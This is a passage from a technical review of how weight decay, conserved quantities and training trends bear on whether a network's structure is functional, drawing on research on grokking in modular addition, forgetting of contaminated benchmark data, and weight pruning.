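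Kunin and colleagues proved a general link between symmetry and conservation in networks, similar to the one in physics. In networks built from common units such as ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, each unit conserves the difference between the sum of its squared incoming weights and the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Kunin and colleagues tested their formulas on VGG-16, an image classifier, trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. The sums of last-layer weights that don't affect the loss decayed exponentially at the rate set by weight decay, almost exactly as predicted. This is direct evidence, in a realistic network, for the neutral rate calculated above. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) looks for conserved quantities in residual networks and in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and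 includes weight decay in its equations.

Real training takes steps of finite size, which slightly breaks the conservation law. In the two-weight model without decay, one ordinary gradient step gives

u² − v² ← (1 − η²L′²)(u² − v²)

The imbalance shrinks a little whenever the slope L′ is not zero. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) measured this kind of drift in two-layer networks at learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The drift was small compared with the quantities involved, and largest at the highest learning rate.

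If the model fits every example exactly, the slope goes to zero and the remaining imbalance lasts indefinitely, but noisy batches keep the slope fluctuating and the erosion continues. With fluctuations of typical size 0.1, the timescale is about 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, but about a billion at 0.0003. A useless imbalance can therefore disappear without weight decay, though at the low learning rates common in language models this would take far longer than training lasts.

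Training can conserve a property whether or not it affects function. In *Untrainable elements determine what physical learning remembers*, Dangol (2026) simulated electrical networks of adjustable resistors that learn by local rules. Two of the rules conserve the sum of the squared conductances, so the conductances' initial overall scale persists throughout training. When every element was adjustable, changing that scale altered what the circuit learned by about three parts in a hundred million. When a few elements were fixed, the same change altered the learned function by a median of 8% with ordinary resistors and 12% with rectifiers, which pass current mainly in one direction.

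Conservation was probably not what made the starting scale matter in the second case, because the scale mattered just as much under a third rule Dangol tried, which steadily reduces the supposedly conserved sum. Whether the quantity persisted was a poor guide, in both directions, to whether it affected the function. These are small simulated circuits rather than neural networks, so they can only show that persistence and an effect on function don't have to go together.

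### How fast language models forget

The decay calculation can be checked against the behaviour of language models. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) deliberately put questions from standard tests into the training data, then measured how quickly the resulting advantage on those questions faded. Memorising the questions lowers the training loss while they are in the data, but the memorised answers are mostly useless for lowering it once the questions are gone.

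Their starting point is the product formula. An update made at step t₁ has, by step t₂, shrunk by the product of all the factors (1 − ηλ) in between, which they call the cumulative weight decay. They prove that this share falls to ε or below once the number of steps since the update is at least

ln(1/ε) / (λ × average learning rate)

For ε = 5% and the values used earlier, this is about 100,000 steps. The calculation uses only the learning-rate schedule and the decay coefficient, so Bordt and colleagues could apply it to models far too large for them to train. In OLMo-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter language model, the direct contribution of the first 40% of training had decayed to about zero by the end. The same was true of the first 10% in Meta's Llama 3 405B, assuming a decay coefficient of 0.1. A 124-million-parameter model that they trained still retained some of its random initial weights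 at the end.

These are estimates of what remains in the weights and don't directly measure what the models forgot. The formula also ignores that an early update can matter indirectly, by changing where later updates take the network. Bordt and colleagues therefore tested how weight decay affected forgetting in the 124-million-parameter model, using four decay coefficients and questions the model had seen 144 times. Stronger decay made forgetting faster. With all four coefficients, the model forgot the questions faster than the cumulative weight decay alone would imply, and forgetting also occurred with no weight decay at all. Updates from new text were presumably overwriting the old ones.

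In the most realistic test, Bordt and colleagues took a checkpoint of OLMo-7B from partway through training and showed it the questions from four benchmarks four times each, which raised its accuracy on them by 17 percentage points on average. They then continued with the normal training data. After 25,000 steps, or 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. On two of the benchmarks the model was no longer significantly better than before it saw the questions, and on the other two it was still about 2 points better.

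At a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, weight decay alone would leave 47% of an unused weight after 25,000 steps. The comparison is loose because accuracy is not proportional to the size of a weight. A model can start getting a question wrong while much of what it stored is still there. Together with the results from the smaller model, the comparison still suggests that the decay timescale is closer to an upper limit on how long useless structure lasts in this setting than to a typical duration. This strengthens the persistence inference in large models trained on a constant supply of new text.

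The expectation that training removes useless patterns holds less well when the data repeat. When Bordt and colleagues trained the small model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), its advantage on the contaminated questions levelled off above zero. They concluded that new data are important for forgetting. Many of the small networks used to study circuits are trained on the same examples thousands of times, so a pattern that levels off in one of them may remain only because nothing in the data overwrites it.

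### Zero or a floor?

A residual that is still shrinking at the last checkpoint could be on its way to zero or to some positive level, and the trend argument treats these very differently. The natural approach is to fit a curve and read off its limit. If the residual is a floor plus an exponentially shrinking part, three equally spaced measurements r₁, r₂ and r₃ are enough (with a changing learning rate, the spacing should be in accumulated decay, the running total of ηλ, rather than in steps):

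floor = (r₁r₃ − r₂²) / (r₁ + r₃ − 2r₂)

Measurements of 1.00, 0.60 and 0.40 give a floor of 0.20, but a small error at one checkpoint can change that estimate substantially. If the last measurement were 0.36, the floor would be zero, and if it were 0.44, the floor would be 0.33.

Choosing the wrong type of curve is just as dangerous. A residual that falls as 1/t goes to zero, and it equals 1, 0.5 and 0.33 at t = 1, 2 and 3. The formula assumes exponential decay, so it gives these values a floor of 0.25. A slow decline towards zero can therefore be mistaken for a floor.

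Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*. Their networks learn to predict simulated physical systems, in this case charged particles exchanging energy with an electromagnetic field. One of the learned numbers is a rate of energy loss. It should be zero in a simulation that conserves energy, but after 400 epochs it was 0.0126. At that rate, the field would lose only 6% of its energy over 500 simulated steps but 99.8% over 50,000.

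The residual looked permanent at first. Adding a loss term that compared energy over longer stretches reduced it only to 0.0107, and penalizing the rate itself did not change it. Wang and colleagues then varied the length of training.

| Epochs | Residual rate | Slope from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.069 | |
| 400 | 0.0126 | −0.74 |
| 1,600 | 0.0035 | −0.92 |
| 6,400 | 0.00026 | −1.88 |

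The slope here is the change in log residual divided by the change in log epochs, so a slope of −1 means that the residual falls as 1/epochs. A straight line through all four points has a slope of −1.055, which gave an estimate of about 27,000 epochs for the residual to reach the target of 0.0001. The 1/epochs rule was dropped after a longer run reached that target in 8,000 to 8,500 epochs. By 27,500 epochs, the residual in that run was about 0.000005 and was falling roughly as 1/epochs^2.5.

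The slopes between neighbouring points got steeper each time, but the single fitted line averaged this away. When a residual approaches a floor, its slope flattens towards zero instead. Checking the local slopes is therefore more informative than fitting one exponent to the whole curve, although a steepening slope can't rule out a floor below the smallest value measured.

Wang and colleagues had also predicted a floor of 0.00041, using the errors of a model trained with no energy loss built in. The residual was already below that at 6,400 epochs. When they repeated the estimate at later checkpoints of the longer run, the predicted floor was close to zero. The first estimate had apparently included error that further training would remove.

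The original 1/epochs pattern may have come partly from how the network stores the rate. It stores a number r and uses r² as the rate, to prevent negative values. If the loss is lowest at a rate of zero and rises with the square of the rate, plain gradient descent on r makes the rate fall as 1/t, because the gradient on r shrinks as r approaches zero. This can't be the whole explanation, since Wang and colleagues used Adam and the later fall was much steeper. But the way a network stores a useless quantity can by itself make that quantity disappear far more slowly than the decay timescale would suggest.

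If a curve really levels off, changing the decay coefficient helps to show why. Doubling it lowers the AdamW noise floor by 29%, but would only lower the rush-hour weight in the courier model, which the loss holds in place, from 4.95 to 4.90. Either way, the run has to continue for several decay timescales after the change for the weight to settle at its new level.

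## How is the argument used in studies of grokking, or delayed generalisation?

Grokking, the late jump in accuracy on unseen examples, is the best-documented case in which weight decay is thought to remove what a network doesn't need. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small transformers trained on arithmetic.

The usual explanation of grokking is a trend argument. The network first memorises the training answers one by one. It then learns a general method, and weight decay removes the memorised answers because they are now redundant. Researchers have worked out the general method for some tasks, so they can test steps of the explanation that they would otherwise have to assume.

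### Adding numbers by adding angles

The standard task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers, a and b, and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. Clock arithmetic is the case p = 12, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The network gives a score, or logit, to each possible answer c from 0 to p − 1, and the answer with the highest score is its prediction.

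Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer does this. It turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and scores each answer by how close its angle is to the total. A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, which takes care of the remainder. The angle for a is wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. The network represents angles by their sines and cosines, and combines them using

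cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The score for answer c is then

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

For example, if p = 7, then 5 + 4 is 9, which becomes 2 after subtracting 7. With k = 1, each unit corresponds to 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so the angles for 5 and 4 are about 257.1 and 205.7 degrees. They add up to about 462.9 degrees, which is the same direction as 102.9 degrees, the angle for 2.

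| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Using two frequencies widens the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. The second frequency matters more when p is large. With p = 113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14, almost as much as the right answer, but −0.990 at k = 35.

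### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues trained their main network with p = 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay coefficient of 1, ten times the typical value for language models. These settings give a decay timescale of 1,000 steps, which is also 1,000 epochs because each step used the whole training set. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or 40 decay timescales.

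The finished network relies on five of the 56 possible frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. To trace the general method back through training, they applied a Fourier transform to the scores at each checkpoint, which rewrites them as a sum of waves in a and b. This gave them two measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after deleting every wave except a constant and those that the general method produces at the key frequencies. It is low if the general method works on its own.
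- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples after deleting only the key frequencies. It is low if the network can fit the training set without the general method.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

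In the first phase, the network fits the training examples without the key frequencies. In the second, it comes to depend on them, although neither the training loss nor the test loss changes. Performance on unseen examples suddenly improves only in the third phase, after the general method is in place. The sum of the squared weights drops sharply at that point, and the weights become more concentrated on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues concluded that weight decay was removing the memorised answers.

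The curves alone would be weak evidence for that. Nanda and colleagues chose the key frequencies by looking at the finished network, so anything training removed was bound to fall outside them. They partly addressed this by calculating the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest. This method requires no knowledge of the final network, and it gave broadly similar curves.

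The ablations are better evidence. The finished network had a test loss of 0.00000024. Removing everything except the key frequencies from its output scores reduced the loss by 70%, while removing any one key frequency raised it substantially. The hidden units affect the scores mainly through ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five key frequencies. Blocking those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each used three or four key frequencies, and the main ablations gave the same results.

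The evidence so far comes from the finished network, but the explanation is about what the other components were doing earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues therefore also kept only the key frequencies at earlier checkpoints, and found that this improved accuracy before the full network's accuracy had improved. The general method was already present, but the rest of the network was making the answers less accurate.

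The timing also fits this explanation. Circuit formation lasted eight decay timescales, long enough for an unused weight to shrink to 0.03% of its size. But at the end of that phase, the memorised answers still dominated the network's output on unseen examples, so the loss was probably still renewing them. Cleanup lasted 4.6 timescales, long enough for an unused weight to shrink to 1% of its size.

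The finished network's embedding, the table that converts each input number into activations, contains a sixth strong frequency that later parts of the network barely use. This doesn't fit neatly with the persistence inference, under which the frequency would count as functional. After 40 timescales it cannot be a remnant of the starting weights, so training must have kept renewing it for some reason.

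The other complication is that cleanup may remove more than memorised answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) divides the training after memorisation into two stages of generalisation. In the first, weight decay also removes stray frequencies from units that already belong to the general method, bringing each unit closer to a single frequency and making the test loss drop sharply. Some of what looks like the removal of memorised answers could therefore be refinement of the general method.

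### Why one circuit replaces the other

Both circuits give the right answers on the training set, so it isn't obvious why weight decay should remove the memorising one. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the general circuit takes over because it is more efficient, meaning it produces larger scores from the same total weight. Once every training answer is right, larger scores still lower the loss by making the network more confident. Minimising the loss therefore raises the scores while weight decay shrinks the weights, and together they favour the circuit that produces larger scores for its weight. Grokking also requires the general circuit to develop more slowly, since otherwise the memorising circuit would never dominate.

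Varma and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two circuits that give identical scores on the training examples. If the general circuit has strength g and the memorising circuit strength m, the training loss depends only on g + m. With the values they used in a simulation, in which the memorising circuit needs weights twice as large for the same output, the weight penalty is proportional to

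g^(5/3) + 4m^(5/3)

Suppose the total strength has to be 9.

| General circuit | Memorising circuit | Weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 155.8 |
| 9 | 0 | 38.9 |
| 8 | 1 | 36.0 |

The split with the smallest penalty is 8 to 1. The memorising circuit shrinks but never disappears, even though the general circuit could do the whole job. This is because the exponent is above 1, so the first bit of strength in either circuit adds very little to the penalty. Varma and colleagues prove that if the exponent is 1 or less, which in their model corresponds to a network with more layers, the less efficient circuit shrinks to zero. So whether a redundant circuit vanishes or levels off can depend on how the layers combine, and levelling off above zero doesn't show that the network needs the circuit.

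The theory also predicts that the general circuit should be less efficient than the memorising one when the training set is small. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every example it stores, while the general circuit needs the same amount however many examples there are. Varma and colleagues tested both claims about weight. They trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorised. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, while networks that used only the general method did not. The results varied a lot between runs, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some of the general ones.

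If the training set is small enough, memorising should require smaller weights than generalising. In the model, suppose the memorising circuit needs weights half as large as the general circuit's. The split with the lowest weight penalty becomes 1 to 8, and weight decay now shrinks the general circuit.

Varma and colleagues predicted that this would happen in real networks, and called it "ungrokking". They trained networks on all the pairs until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on a small subset of those pairs, with no new data. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other pairs fell from near 100% to near zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The threshold was almost the same for every decay coefficient they tried. The theory predicts this, because the threshold depends on which circuit needs smaller weights to produce the same outputs, not on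 how strong the decay is. They also found ungrokking in many other arithmetic tasks.

I find this the most important result here for the shrinkage inference, because training shrinks a circuit that implements the correct method for adding numbers.

The memorising circuit still gives the right answer to every training example, and training shrinks it only because a more efficient circuit does the same job on the few examples that remain. Someone who saw only the curve of its decline would wrongly conclude that it was accidental.

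Inferring function from persistence is unreliable here too, because even a long-lasting pattern may be replaced when a more efficient one forms. When Varma and colleagues trained networks from scratch on sets near the threshold, a few reached middling accuracy on unseen pairs and stayed there, apparently with both circuits active. One run stayed at about 55% for 10 million epochs, or roughly 10,000 decay timescales at the paper's default settings, before rising to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that the two circuits were about equally efficient until training produced a better version of the general one.

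A network can also keep a general circuit in conditions where training would not have built it. Networks that already had the circuit kept about 70% accuracy on unseen pairs with only 800 to 1,000 training examples, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach the same level.

To track the two circuits, Varma and colleagues subtracted the part of the scores that the angle method explains and treated the residual as memorisation. They warn that this understates memorisation, because both circuits raise the score of the right answer on training examples and the subtraction credits some of the overlap to the angle method. In one run, the residual's score for the right answer had reached about zero by epoch 4,000. After that, the general circuit's score began to fall while the test loss kept improving, so part of a useful pattern was shrinking as the network got better.

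In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) also found competition between circuits in a different task, sparse parity. The input is a string of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them, which the network has to identify. At regular points in training, the researchers ranked the hidden units by the size of their incoming weights and counted how many of the top units were needed to reproduce all of the network's predictions. This number fell sharply when the network began to generalise, and in the five finished networks it was only six or eight out of 1,000.

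For most of training, the average weight of those few units was similar to that of other units. Shortly before the network generalised, it grew rapidly, while the weights of most other units decayed towards zero. A researcher who stopped just before this growth began would have had no reason to pick out those few units.

Merrill and colleagues also question whether the early network only memorises. In a separate experiment on modular addition, accuracy on unseen pairs was above chance well before grokking. This accuracy matched the share of unseen pairs that a network could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling a training example. The network had apparently learned that a + b equals b + a, so the early structure, which the general method later replaced, could already generalise to some unseen pairs.

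### Shrinking the weights without changing the answers

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) analyses what weight decay does after a network has memorised its training examples. Large networks can usually fit their training examples in many ways, and these solutions form a connected surface in the space of possible weights. The paper proves that near this surface the loss gradient points almost straight towards or away from it. The loss therefore keeps the network on the surface but hardly moves it along the surface. Weight decay moves the network along the surface, in whichever direction reduces the total size of the weights fastest.

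Musat gives a small example in which a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this perfectly. The weights start at −1 and 1. Both inputs are 1, so the gradient changes both weights equally and takes them to about 0 and 2. The model now fits its training example but ignores the first number, so it would answer 2 for 3 + 1. Weight decay then moves the weights slowly along the line of perfect solutions to about 1 and 1, which lowers the sum of their squares from 4 to 2 and lets the model add any two numbers.

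The difference between the weights disappears in the second stage. It came from their random starting values, and the loss gradient never changed it, so it shrank at the rate set by weight decay alone. "Accidental" describes this difference accurately, but not memorised answers, which the loss gradient produced.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, independently proved a similar result. With very weak weight decay, the network first settles on a solution almost as if there were no decay. After a time proportional to 1/λ, its weights begin to shrink. They stress that the proof does not guarantee a lower test loss. Smaller weights often go with better generalisation, but on a small enough training set the solution with the smallest weights may be the memorised one, as ungrokking suggests.

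Both proofs assume infinitely small steps and vanishingly weak weight decay. Musat's covers squared-error loss, and Boursier and colleagues exclude the common case in which a classifier can keep lowering its loss by growing its weights forever. Nanda's and Varma's networks are classifiers of that kind, trained with strong weight decay, so the theorems don't strictly apply to them. Musat tested the prediction in small networks trained on modular addition with squared-error loss. The networks' updates matched the predicted direction most closely during grokking.

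In a further simulation, Musat kept the training loss at exactly zero and updated only the first layer, using an equation derived from the theory. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000, and the numbers formed circles. This suggests that the pressure towards smaller weights can build the general method as well as remove the memorised answers. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) similarly describes weight decay as a threshold for the wave-like structure to form.

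Researchers still disagree about how much grokking depends on weight decay. Nanda's networks grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a change to training that discourages overfitting). Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, reports grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay and in one of 24 without it. Boursier and colleagues note that classifiers can grok without weight decay, though usually later and less abruptly. The learning rule matters too, since *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that several alternatives to ordinary gradient descent fit the training set but never generalise.

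### Memorising wrong answers

When the training data is correct, memorisation and the general method give the same answer for every training example, so it is hard to tell what each contributes. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) separated them in *To Grok or Not to Grok* by training two-layer networks on half of all the pairs for p = 97, with 35% of the training answers replaced by random ones. The general method cannot produce these wrong answers, so a network that gives them must have memorised them.

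The result depended on the strength of weight decay.

| Decay coefficient | Wrong training answers | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Memorised | Near 100% |
| 5 | Partly memorised | Near 100% |
| 15 | Not retained | Near 100% |
| 20 | Not retained | Reaches 100%, then falls to chance |

With no weight decay, the network learned both the general method and the wrong answers in its training data. With a coefficient of 15, it gave the correct sum even for examples whose training answer was wrong, so its accuracy on the training set was only about 65%. These settings are extreme. At a learning rate of 0.01, a coefficient of 15 gives a decay timescale of about seven steps, in a run of 2,000.

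Doshi and colleagues also distinguished the hidden units that memorised from those that generalised. They scored each unit by how closely its weights followed a single wave. In the network trained without weight decay, the units formed two groups. When the least wave-like units were removed first, the network reproduced fewer of the wrong training answers, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high. Removing the most wave-like units first lowered accuracy on unseen pairs, while the network still reproduced most of the wrong answers. Stronger weight decay left fewer memorising units, and at a decay strength of 15 almost none remained.

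The memorising units would count as accidental under the shrinkage inference, but they lowered the training loss, and training accuracy fell when weight decay removed them. They hurt performance only on unseen pairs, which were not used in training.

In networks with little or no weight decay, the memorising units did harm but also helped, by cancelling small errors in the general method's scores. These errors were too small to change which answer scored highest, so they affected the loss but not the accuracy. As Doshi and colleagues removed memorising units from the network with no weight decay, its test loss went up and down instead of steadily improving.

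The wrong answers can also lose their influence while the units that store them remain. When Doshi and colleagues added a batch normalization layer, it learned to turn down the output of the memorising units, while the mix of wave-like and other units hardly changed. A researcher tracking the memorising units' weights would see them persist and might think the network still relied on those units.

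At a coefficient of 20, weight decay destroyed the general method too. The network first generalised perfectly, then its weights shrank towards zero until its accuracy fell to chance. Networks that had only memorised seemed immune to this collapse. Doshi and colleagues suggest that near the general solution, the gradient weakens especially fast as the weights shrink, so it cannot counteract the decay. They saw the collapse only with adaptive optimizers such as AdamW and with certain kinds of unit.

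Too much decay can undo learning under plain gradient descent as well. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 runs on addition with p = 23, each with a different combination of learning rate and decay coefficient. In its examples, a run with a decay timescale of about 35,000 steps only memorised the training set, while one with a timescale of about 3,600 steps grokked, reaching 90% accuracy on unseen pairs after 8,300 steps. With a timescale of about 560 steps, the network fitted the training set and then lost it again. The shrinkage inference works only when decay is strong enough to remove the memorised answers but too weak to remove the general method.

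### Why the argument does well here

Modular addition is unusually favourable to the trend argument. Researchers know the algorithm, so they can say in advance what a functional component should look like and measure everything else as a residual. Training lasts for dozens of weight-decay timescales, so a useless weight has time to disappear, whereas a language model's training run may last only a few. The networks are also small enough for researchers to remove either the general method or the residual and see what happens. Much of the confidence in the explanation comes from these ablations, because the residual would have shrunk in the same way if it had been doing something useful that the general method later took over.

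Memorisation had a function early in training, so "accidental" is the wrong word for it. In the first 1,400 epochs of Nanda's main run, the network fitted its training examples almost entirely without the key frequencies. The memorised answers were there because they lowered the loss, so they were functional in both the historical sense and the loss sense. Once the general method had taken over, "vestigial" was a better description of what remained of them. Even that word doesn't suit the wrong answers in Doshi's networks, which were still lowering the training loss when weight decay removed them. Weight decay did so because the reduction in loss was smaller than the penalty on the weights that stored them.

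## How is the argument used to prune networks?

Pruning means deleting weights from a network, usually by setting them to zero, so that it is smaller and takes less computation to run. Engineers have to guess which weights the network can do without, and some use trends over training to decide. This is a practical test of the shrinkage inference, because if the weights that training shrinks are accidental, deleting them should do little harm.

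The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, ranks weights by their current absolute value alone and deletes the smallest. Engineers often do this in stages while the remaining weights keep training, making the largest cuts first. On a common schedule that ends with 90% of the weights deleted, about 79% have been deleted by the halfway point.

### Scoring weights by their trend

Magnitude pruning has a weakness when engineers adapt an existing model to a new task, which they call fine-tuning. Fine-tuning barely changes the weights, so the smallest ones beforehand are mostly still the smallest afterwards, and the rule deletes much the same weights whatever the task. Sanh, Wolf and Rush (2020), in *Movement Pruning*, proposed scoring each weight by its trend during fine-tuning instead. Leaving out a constant factor, the score is

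S = −(g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ + … + g_Tw_T)

where w is the weight and g is the loss gradient at each step. If a weight is positive and its gradient is negative, gradient descent increases the weight and S rises. S also rises if the weight is negative and its gradient is positive. In both cases the loss is pushing the weight away from zero. When the loss pushes a weight towards zero, S falls.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, and the gradient pushes a large weight down and a small weight up for three steps.

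| | Large weight | Small weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at each step | 1 | −1 |
| Value at each step | 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 | 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 |
| Final value | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Score S | −2.37 | 0.18 |

If only one can stay, magnitude pruning keeps the large weight and movement pruning keeps the small one.

S is not quite the same as the trend in a weight's size, because weight decay also changes the size. For plain gradient descent with small steps, the two are related by

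S ≈ (w_T² − w₀²) / (2η) + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_T²)

where w₀ and w_T are the starting and final values, η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. The second term adds back what decay took away, so S counts only the push from the loss gradient. In the courier model with λ = 0.01, the rush-hour weight sits still at 4.95, but its score rises by about 0.245 at every step. The red-label weight's score stays at zero while decay shrinks the weight. Raw shrinkage can therefore mean only that the loss is indifferent to a weight, whereas a negative score means that the loss has pushed it down.

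Even a negative score doesn't show that a weight is useless. Suppose the rain weight had started at 15 and training had lowered it to its best value of 10. Its score would be well below zero, so movement pruning would delete it before the useless red-label weight. Sanh and colleagues' method partly guards against this because deleted weights keep their values and their scores keep changing. Without the rain weight, the model would predict too little lateness, so its score would start to rise and the weight could return.

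The score S can also be read as a running total of rough, simulated ablations, because −gw at each step is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise if the weight were zero. The estimate is good for small weights but can be badly wrong for large ones. When the rain weight is 15, for example, it predicts that deleting the weight would lower the loss by 75, but deletion would actually raise the loss by 37.5.

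### Results on BERT

Sanh and colleagues tested both rules while fine-tuning BERT on three language tasks. On one of them, the question-answering test SQuAD, the unpruned model had an F1 score of 88.1 out of 100. F1 measures how well the words of an answer match the reference answer. The soft version of movement pruning in the table keeps every weight whose score is above a threshold, instead of keeping a fixed percentage of the weights, and adds a penalty that pushes those scores down.

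| Weights left | Magnitude | Movement | Soft movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.5 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| 3% | 54.5 | 76.3 | 79.9 |

The three methods ranked in the same order on the other two tasks with 3% of the weights left. But when more than 70% remained, magnitude pruning did best, with little or no loss of accuracy, while movement pruning's accuracy fell quickly even after modest cuts.

A likely explanation is that the two situations call for different information. When most weights can stay, the engineer only has to find some that do almost nothing. Weights close to zero usually fit that description, whereas a shrinking weight may still be large and important. When only 3% can stay, the engineer has to delete many weights that do something, and the direction of the loss gradient helps to show which ones the new task favours. If so, trends are more useful for ranking useful weights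 than for identifying useless ones, which is what the shrinkage inference uses them to do.

The size of the advantage at 3% is also in doubt. Kurtic and Alistarh (2022), in *GMP*, kept the magnitude rule but improved the training around it. They made a large first cut to leave more time for recovery, changed the learning-rate schedule, and adjusted how the pruned model learned from the unpruned model's outputs. With 3% of the weights left and the same 10 epochs, magnitude pruning scored 81.3 on SQuAD. Among results that also used an unpruned model's outputs in training, the best for movement pruning was 82.3, and Sanh and colleagues' result for magnitude pruning was 59.6. Across three tasks and two levels of pruning, magnitude pruning with the improved training beat movement pruning in four of six comparisons.

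Kurtic and Alistarh warned against concluding that magnitude is the better criterion, because their training recipe also improved a more advanced pruning method and might have improved movement pruning too. *How to Prune Your Language Model* (2023) also attributes the poor reputation of magnitude pruning on BERT mainly to badly designed schedules. So most of the original gap of more than 20 points probably came from differences in how well the networks recovered from pruning, rather than from how informative a weight's trend is.

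All these comparisons also measure whole networks after retraining. Retraining can adjust the surviving weights to compensate for the deleted ones, so a high final score doesn't show that the deleted weights had no function.

### Weights already heading for zero

A more direct test of trends came from research on "lottery tickets". In 2019 Frankle and Carbin trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the rest to their initial values and trained it again. The smaller network often did as well as the original or better. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues studied why deletion worked so well. They trained four small image classifiers, one on handwritten digits and three on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

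Deleting a weight both sets it to zero and stops it from training. To separate these effects, Zhou and colleagues froze the unwanted weights at their random initial values instead. The networks generally did significantly worse than when the weights were set to zero, so the value of zero mattered. One possible reason was that magnitude pruning tends to select weights that training was already moving towards zero, so deleting them moves them further in the same direction.

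They tested this by freezing each unwanted weight at zero if it had moved towards zero during training, and at its initial value if it had moved away. The resulting networks performed as well as ordinary lottery tickets at low levels of pruning and better at high levels.

That result could have come simply from having fewer zeros, so Zhou and colleagues added two controls. In one, they set the same number of unwanted weights to zero but chose them at random. In the other, they reversed the rule and zeroed the unwanted weights that had moved away from zero. Both did significantly worse than the original treatment, and the reversed rule also did worse than freezing every unwanted weight at its initial value. The direction in which a weight moved during training therefore helped identify whether it should be set to zero.

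How a weight changed during training was informative for the surviving weights as well. Performance improved further when Zhou and colleagues also started the survivors at zero if they had shrunk in the previous round. When they kept the weights whose absolute values had grown most, the networks did at least as well as with the usual rule of keeping the largest weights.

This is some of the best evidence for the shrinkage inference, but it supports a narrower claim. The experiment compares zero with a weight's random starting value, not with its trained value. If training moves a weight from 0.5 to 0.2, zero is closer to the trained value than 0.5 is. Freezing the weight at zero may well be better than freezing it at 0.5, but the network may still need the remaining 0.2. A surviving weight that restarts at zero can be trained back to whatever value the network needs.

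### Letting deleted connections grow back

Many pruning methods can restore weights they have removed, which suggests that the first judgment about a weight is not always reliable. An early one, *Dynamic Network Surgery for Efficient DNNs* (2016), restores connections that later appear important, on the grounds that a connection may be redundant only while certain others exist.

Lin, Barba and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Model Pruning with Feedback*, measured how long decisions about which weights to prune keep changing. Their method runs the pruned network but keeps a full copy of the weights. Gradients from the pruned network update every weight in the copy, including the deleted ones. Every 16 steps, the method chooses again which weights to keep, taking the largest, and a deleted weight returns if it has grown enough to be among them.

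In one image classifier pruned by 95%, only 5% of the decisions to keep or prune a weight changed after epoch 157 of 200. Lin and colleagues describe the choice of weights as having settled early, apart from a small share that keep switching. But the final network keeps only 5% of its weights, so the number still switching was about as large as the number kept. The learning rate had also fallen to a twenty-fifth of its peak by then, which would slow the switching whether or not the decisions were right.

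Some of the switches are probably near-ties, where it matters little which weight stays. Allowing reversals improved accuracy modestly. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a pruning target of 90%, Lin and colleagues reached 74.6% accuracy, compared with 73.4% for gradual magnitude pruning. At a lower level of pruning, a better-tuned run of the gradual method reached 75.6%, compared with 75.1% for Lin and colleagues' method, though it had started from a more accurate network.

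Other methods never train the full network. In *Rigging the Lottery*, Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019) started with a random selection of connections. Every 100 steps they deleted some of the connections with the smallest weights and added the same number of absent connections, choosing those with the largest gradients. They compared this with other ways of training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 90% of its connections missing.

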